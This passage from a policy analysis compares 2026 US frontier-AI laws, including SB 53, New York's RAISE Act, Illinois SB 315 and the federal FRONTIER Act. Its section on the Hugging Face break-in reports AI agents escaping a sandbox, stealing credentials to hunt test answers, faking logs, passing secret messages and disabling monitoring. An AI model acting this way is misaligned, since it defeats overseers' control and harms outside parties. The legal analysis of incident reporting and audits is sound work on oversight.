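| Commerce rule under Executive Order 14110 | Report the result in confidence when Commerce asked | Yes |
| SB 1047, final version | Keep a record of the result, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and report on the risk to the attorney general | Not if the risk was unreasonable |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Test for unreasonable risk and publish its safety protocol | Not if the risk was unreasonable |
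| S. 2938 | Take part in federal testing and hand over materials on request | Yes |

Neither the Commerce rule nor S. 2938 would have made such a result public, so neither would have created the pressure from customers, journalists and courts that supporters of disclosure can cite as a benefit of publication. That pressure also works slowly, and a weapon can do its damage before customers react.

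Doubts about what a test can show apply when the test finds no problem, not when testers have reproduced a failure. A law could therefore forbid developers from releasing a model with an uncorrected failure, without requiring anyone to attest that the model is safe. On its own, such a ban would again reward developers for not looking for failures, so the law would also have to require them to test with reasonable care.

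### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The leading federal bill of 2026 would have someone other than the developer judge risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft in June as part of a much larger package (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the safety provisions as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal so far, but said it might not fully satisfy either safety advocates or technology companies.

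The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places heavier duties on bigger developers:

- **All frontier developers** must publish a report with each new model, including any catastrophic risk assessments under their framework and the results. They may not knowingly make inaccurate statements in it, but the bill excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.
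- **Large developers** must also publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly process audit of whether they did. The bill defines them as developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so it would cover a company that spends heavily but earns little.
- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

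Developers must report critical safety incidents to Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Incidents include any loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, so the public would learn of it only through the developer's report on the model, if at all. Breaching these reporting duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

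At least every six months, the verifiers must assess whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

That calculation may be impossible to do well. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. A verifier could rarely determine from current tests which probability is closer to the truth.

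The verifier's lead assessor must sign the report and certify that it is accurate and complete, and that the verifier was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the rules. The assessor does not certify that the model is safe. Commerce must revoke the verifier's licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report every weakness they can think of, which might make the serious ones harder to notice.

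Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, argues that legislators cannot write testing rules that keep up with the technology. It prefers a single public standard, with competing verifiers that improve their own methods and can lose their licences. It also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". So even a supporter of the bill thinks it could leave a known danger uncorrected for too long.

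The bill has made little progress. In September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Representative Frank Pallone is in line to chair the committee from January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

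Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, citing Politico, that as of 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues also mention the Leadership Now Project, a business group that wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

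Two other federal proposals differ in how much they would require of companies. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, describe a bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, even if no one had been harmed. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A Senate proposal would enforce a duty of care by letting the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions. Neither had become law when Merken and Scarcella wrote in September.

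### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The one-page text commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

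Some of the accord's wording is stronger than anything in the bills. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises controls to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this guarantees an outcome, so a single unauthorized intrusion would break the promise. Companies can accept such wording more easily when nobody can sue them over it.

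The outside auditor has the narrower task of assessing whether the controls "are operating as intended". The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Companies promise to monitor and check their models, but none of the accord's four commitments requires them to publish the results or send them to the government, so outsiders may never learn what they find. Biden's order would have given the government test results but no power to require tests.

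The accord remains voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a turn towards self-policing, a few months after Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to scrutinise models before release. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. The signatories accept that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

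## California's SB 53: publish a plan, follow it and do not mislead

California's SB 53 makes commitments like those companies made in the White House accord legally binding, although each developer still writes most of its own. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described it as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

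The Act requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, report what their assessments found, and avoid misleading anyone about any of this. Legislators wrote in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they did not make due care a duty under the Act.

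### Which developers and which dangers

Section 22757.11 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model includes later fine-tuning. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents and make no false statements about catastrophic risk. The law's other duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

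The Act covers only catastrophic risk. The 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage must come from a single incident in which a model (1) gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) evades the control of its developer or user, or (3) without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Risks from information already public in similar form do not count. A developer can therefore comply without publishing anything about, for example, the medical advice its chatbot gives.

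### The ten subjects of the plan

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, but the developer makes the important choices on each.

| Subject | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. National, international and industry standards | Which to adopt |
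| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where they lie, and how to test for them |
| 3. Safeguards that follow from the assessments | Which to use, and at what point |
| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Who decides, and how much risk is too much |
| 5. Outside assessment of risks and safeguards | Whom to use, and for what |
| 6. Updates to the framework | What triggers one, and how much a model must change to need a new report |
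| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | How strong it should be |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | How to spot them and respond |
| 9. Internal governance | Who makes sure that staff follow the plan |
| 10. Risks from the developer's own use of its models | How to assess them, including the risk that a model gets round oversight |

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". It makes developers explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. On that reading, a developer could meet the fifth requirement by writing that it uses no outside assessors.

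Section 22757.12(b) requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval, so it can weaken its framework as long as it explains why.

### Reports to the public and to the state

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report under section 22757.12(c) by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must add four summaries:

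- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which it involved outside evaluators
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

It can put all of this in the system card it would probably publish anyway.

The developer must summarise its test results, so it cannot announce a test without reporting the outcome. But the summary can leave out most of what a reader needs to judge a result, because the Act does not require developers to disclose the number of trials, the wording of the questions or the effort testers put into drawing out hidden abilities.

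Developers do not have to publish a transparency report on a model they use only internally. Instead, section 22757.12(d) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. As with the Commerce Department's abandoned rule, a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send. California's law is stricter in that the framework must describe how the developer assesses these risks, and the developer must do what it described. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that if a law sets no minimum for risk assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or make them less rigorous.

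Section 22757.13 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a note of whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

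The public has no right to see incident reports or summaries of internal use. The Office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the Act has no similar provision for the summaries. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The Act does not assign anyone to compare the published and full versions.

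### Penalties and whistleblowers

Under section 22757.15, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so the Act imposes duties on them but sets no penalty for breaching them.

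The maximum penalty is low for companies of this size. Even a developer with just over $500 million in yearly revenue takes in more than $1 million a day, so it could earn back the penalty for a skipped review by releasing its model a day earlier. Bad publicity from the violation might cost it more than the penalty.

Outsiders will rarely know that a company skipped a review, so detecting breaches depends largely on its employees. The Act adds whistleblower protections in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove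 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

"Covered employee" means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition probably excludes an engineer on a product team who notices that a promised test never happened. Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law. It is less clear what protects a product engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law.

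### How "comply with" changes a voluntary plan

Before 2026, a developer that skipped a step in its published plan risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for misleading someone, as in the SolarWinds case. Under SB 53, the Attorney General has to prove only that the plan called for a step and the developer did not take it, not that anyone relied on the plan or was harmed. Good faith is no defence, because the Act's good-faith exception applies only to false statements.

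Suppose one developer promises that a second team will review every model before release, and another promises this only "where appropriate". Both release a harmless model without that review. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, though they did the same thing. A company lawyer who noticed this would advise replacing "will" with "may" throughout the framework.

There are several replies to this worry. A framework must describe an approach to each of the ten subjects, and the penalty section covers failure to publish a "compliant document", so a page of good intentions would not be enough. A developer that weakens an existing promise must publish its reasons, which invites questions from journalists and its own staff. And because the penalty is so small, a developer risks little by leaving a specific promise in the document, though it also has less reason to honor that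 promise.

These replies show that the law sets a minimum level of detail, but a low one. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave twelve frameworks in 2025 show where developers started before the Act took effect. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has since found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Competition alone could explain this, but SB 53 did not prevent it.

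No agency has clear authority to set a higher minimum. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General write rules on the Act's definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The final version only requires the state's Department of Technology to send the legislature recommended changes each year. The courts would therefore decide how much detail a framework needs if the Attorney General sued over a vague one.

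### The ban on misleading statements

Section 22757.12(e) bars all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The ban covers confidential reports, blog posts and interviews as well as the documents the Act requires.

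The exception protects a statement only if it was made in good faith and "was reasonable under the circumstances". An executive might sincerely tell reporters that the company tested whether its model could help with nerve agents, without asking whether anyone had run the tests. That executive would have acted in good faith but not reasonably. SB 53 is therefore stricter with careless speakers than section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, which excuses honest ignorance.

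The exception therefore creates a limited duty of inquiry. It protects a developer only if the developer had reasonable grounds for what it said, which usually means that someone checked. But the duty applies only to claims the developer makes, whether required or voluntary, so a developer that writes little beyond the four summaries has few claims to check.

The Act does not define "materially". Securities law judges materiality by what would matter to an investor, but legislators wrote in the Act's findings that they wanted reporting to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. A court could therefore reasonably treat a dangerous result as material even if it cost almost nothing to fix.

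### Three reports on 300 questions

The ban's effect depends on what went wrong between the test and the report. In each case below, a large developer asks its model 300 questions about biological weapons.

A developer might use software to grade a model's answers, have two biologists check a sample, and report that no answer was harmful, when the software had missed three harmful ones. The statement is false and probably material, but the good-faith exception should protect the developer because it believed the statement and had checked the grading sensibly. If someone at the company later finds the mistake and the developer keeps repeating the figure, it can no longer claim good faith.

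Suppose a developer asks a model each test question once, in plain wording, makes no attempt to draw out hidden abilities, and reports exactly that. The report misleads nobody, so the developer breaches the Act only if its framework promised a better test, even if every competent tester would call the method inadequate. The developer may also be in breach if it shortens the report to "our assessment found no significant biological risk". Readers would assume that a serious search lay behind that statement, much as investors would under *Omnicare*, and a developer that knew how little it had searched would struggle to defend the statement as reasonable.

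If a developer knows that twelve of its model's answers would help an attacker, but reports that the model "refused dangerous requests in our tests" without mentioning them, the statement is misleading and the developer cannot claim good faith. If it ran the test under its framework, it has also failed in its duty to summarise the results. It could lawfully have redacted details that would help an attacker, but it would normally have had to tell readers what kind of information was missing and why. If a research team found the twelve answers in an experiment outside the framework, the duty to summarise results would not apply, but the statement would still be misleading.

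If the third developer had reported all twelve answers honestly, it could have released the model without fixing it, unless its own framework forbade that. The Act sets no threshold that a model must stay below and does not require anyone to judge whether the model is safe.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The state's reporting duty had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. KQED reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to outside software libraries. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access and used stolen credentials and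 other methods to get into Hugging Face in search of the answers to the test.

Section 22757.11(d) defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No, since nobody reported an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | Almost certainly not: it was an autonomous cyberattack, but the known damage is far below the Act's thresholds |
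| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The break-in counts as the fourth kind only if it meets all three of its elements. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, were unsure it met the first because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local. Faking a log is a clear case of deceiving a monitor.

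The second element is probably met too. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED interprets the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy, because the break-in hurt nobody physically, did limited financial damage and was far from a disaster with 50 casualties. But the Act's definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control, and the agents did both. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The company also described it as evidence that highly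 capable agents can now get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Having written that, OpenAI would find it hard to maintain that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

The state took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR had not yet published its findings about the logs. The Office later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

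It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, and any report would be confidential. If the incident had qualified when OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, the report would have been due by 5 August at the latest. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could include the Office.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and those did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned about the OpenAI attack from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers to whom OpenAI gave access. The researchers accepted conditions that an official investigator might have refused. They looked at only 18 days of activity, though OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine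 how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Arnold and Llerena identify a circular problem in the definition: often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the episode signals greater danger, without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. They would require developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when it harms nobody, and would let an agency adjust the list of reportable incidents and demand details. A developer could then send a short notice first and a fuller account after dealing with the emergency.

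### A lawsuit under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. On 16 November he sued. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

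These accusations resemble two of the breaches in SB 53: making misleading statements about managing risk and failing to follow one's own framework. But the caption of the complaint cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also argues that OpenAI's testing was unsafe, and SB 53 sets no standard for safe testing. The Act states that its duties add to those under other laws, so a developer that complies with it can still lose a case like this one.

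OpenAI rejects the case. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and said the company would continue to work with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint also suggests that the state had learned little from the Act's reporting duties. Bonta writes that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. If the Office's reading of the definition is right, few of those episodes were reportable. In October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable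 monitoring. That looks closer to a critical safety incident, but whether it counts as one depends on whether the agents used deception and on how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe.

### Changes in California since the attack

Outsiders can see whether a developer has posted a framework and a transparency report, but not whether it follows the framework or has sent the state what the law requires. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was describing a lack of information, not evidence that companies are breaking the law.

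OpenAI asked California to toughen the Act that same month. On 16 September it published its own framework for disclosing incidents, promising to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain", as quoted in Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. This commitment is broader than the Act's definition, though OpenAI can withdraw it.

California has also begun to regulate AI auditors. Two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September require them to register with the state and allow them to seek an official credential, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, unlike the audit rules in New York and Illinois.

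*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, examines how to put SB 53 into practice. It treats the Act mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Like the California Report, from which it takes its title, it calls for public bodies to verify what companies disclose. It describes some basic choices as still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI systems that could fully automate AI research.

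So far the Act has done more to establish trust than to set up verification. It gives no official the right to inspect a developer's tests, and Bonta had to use subpoenas and then a lawsuit to seek details of OpenAI's incidents. Some of the Carnegie contributors may soon deal with these questions in their jobs, since one writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

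On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Such standards would begin to fill the gap that SB 53 leaves when a developer tests badly and reports it truthfully.

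## New York and Illinois: more detailed reports and outside audits

New York and Illinois modelled their frontier-AI laws on California's SB 53 and strengthened its weakest part, the checking of developers' reports. New York created a state office that can demand more information, and Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. None of the three laws limits how dangerous a model may be or requires anyone to declare it safe.

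The three laws define frontier models, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in nearly the same words, and their frameworks cover the same ten subjects. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, and mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The laws differ mainly in the details below.

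| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject | Same as California |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
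| Can an agency add reporting duties? | No | Yes | Only on the registration form |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### New York's office

On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the RAISE Act she had signed in December 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect in 2027. It drops both the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk and the duty to test for such a risk. As in California, "due care" appears only in the legislative findings.

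New York requires more detail than California, though a detailed account of a poor method still complies. A developer that wrote "we use outside assessors where appropriate" might satisfy California, but would struggle to argue that it had described its practice in detail, as New York requires. Most developers will probably publish a single framework for all three states, so New York's wording could raise the minimum level of detail in all of them.

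A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the Act. The office can write rules to implement the Act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information about the aftermath of an incident. The office could plausibly also require developers to publish the number of trials behind each test result and the effort testers made to draw out hidden abilities, both of which California lets developers leave out of their summaries. But the Act does not expressly let the office order a test, inspect a model or set a pass mark.

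New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the second trigger. A developer therefore cannot delay its report until it has finished investigating, which partly answers Arnold and Llerena's complaint that reporting duties can depend on an investigation nobody has done yet. But both states copied California's four kinds of incident, so people could still dispute whether a developer had to report another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, although the deadline would be shorter than California's.

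Large developers must also register in both states by filing a disclosure statement with their addresses, main owners and contacts. The statement need not mention testing. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and large developers must share the cost of administering the law. A developer that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

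### What an Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The House had passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that California and New York have no equivalent to the law's audit requirement. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, describes the audit as a move from transparency to independent verification.

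The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor does not need a licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

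The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish its framework and follow it, issue transparency reports, provide the state with summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, and avoid misleading statements. Other sections cover incident reports and whistleblower protection. A developer could therefore conceal a critical safety incident from the state and still comply with everything the auditor has to check, unless its own framework promised to report such incidents or it made misleading statements about them.

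The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act does not define. The phrase ordinarily allows for minor lapses. Publishing a revised framework on day 33 instead of day 30 would probably be a minor lapse, but skipping a promised test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would not. Two competent auditors might disagree about whether a developer substantially complied if it ran four of its five promised tests on a model it then sold to only a few customers. The report must describe any material deviation, explain it, and recommend ways to improve compliance.

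Under the Illinois Act, a developer can be penalized even if its auditor was satisfied. The Attorney General may seek penalties from any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the Act does not qualify "fails" with "substantially". The severity of the breach affects only the size of the penalty. A published finding that the developer skipped a safeguard could also give the Attorney General a reason to investigate, which California's officials have lacked until an incident became public.

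The auditor must also provide a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, the procedures that make sure staff do what the company has promised. The assessment includes whether the developer has put senior people in charge of carrying out its commitments and given them enough power to do so. An auditor might ask whether engineers can release a model before the safety team signs off, who can overrule that team, and whether the company's systems record any override.

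This part of the audit goes further than the conflict minerals audit, in which nobody judges how well a company's procedures work. But the Act gives no standard for good controls, so the auditor will have to choose or invent one. A company may also have excellent controls for carrying out a bad plan.

### Who sees the report

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer published under the Act. This should reveal some facts that California could get only by subpoena. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking.

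The report must name the people who carried out the audit, list any conflicts of interest, and explain the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs it, "certifying the results of the audit". Those results concern the developer's compliance and controls, not whether its models are safe.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

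The state also gets only the redacted copy, and the developer may still redact the report if officials ask for access to it. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some by other means, such as an investigation. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterwards. It may redact only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, so it could not normally redact the fact that it skipped a review.

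The 2027 duties are lighter. As the Act is worded, developers must publish transparency reports from the start of that year, though Illinois does not require a framework until a year later. Large developers must also publish their risk assessment summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims", so outside researchers could compare reports more easily.

### A weak plan, faithfully followed

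Suppose a developer commits in its framework to asking each new model 300 questions about biological weapons, once each and in plain wording. The framework requires extra safeguards only if 30 or more answers (10%) would help an attacker. A second team must check the scoring before release, and a named vice-president can stop the release if the team has not done so.

The developer runs the test and finds 12 harmful answers. Since 12 is below the threshold of 30, it adds no safeguards. The second team checks the scoring, and the vice-president confirms that the team has done so. The developer then publishes the method, the threshold and the result, and releases the model.

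The auditor reads the records, interviews the staff and correctly finds that the developer has substantially complied and that its controls work. The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether 10% is a sensible threshold, and the only recommendations it requires are on how to comply better. New York's requirement for detail wouldn't help either, because the developer has described its threshold exactly.

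A second developer promises to make 3,000 varied attempts to draw out dangerous help, to withhold the model if any attempt succeeds, and to have a separate team finish a review before release. None succeeds, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1% if the attempts were independent. But the review ends two days after release, which the auditor may have to report as a material deviation.

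A customer who compared only the auditors' conclusions would pick the first developer, even though its model's failure rate was forty times the upper bound for the second developer's model. The customer could see this difference by also reading the transparency reports. The audit makes those reports more useful by confirming that the developers wrote them honestly, but someone still has to read them and judge the plans.

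Some audits may examine the tests more closely. The auditor has to check for misleading statements, so if a developer claims "our testing shows no significant biological risk", the auditor may ask how much testing it did. A developer could avoid such questions by publishing only its numerical results and the threshold.

A yearly audit gives developers more reason than SB 53 does to make few promises and make them easy to meet. New York requires more detail, which partly counters this, but a new developer can still start with an undemanding plan.

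### California's two auditor laws

California instead regulates the auditors without requiring developers to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

SB 813 began as a certification scheme. Under the 2025 version, private panels accredited by the Attorney General would "certify and monitor" developers that met their safety standards, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The law firm Pillsbury explained that certified developers would gain protection from some legal claims. That protection would have given developers an incentive to look for the panel that certified most easily.

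The bill changed considerably over the next year. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of the January 2026 version, describes a new state commission to oversee independent verification organizations, which would assess AI systems. It lists the bill's source as Fathom, the non-profit that also supports licensed verifiers in the federal FRONTIER Act.

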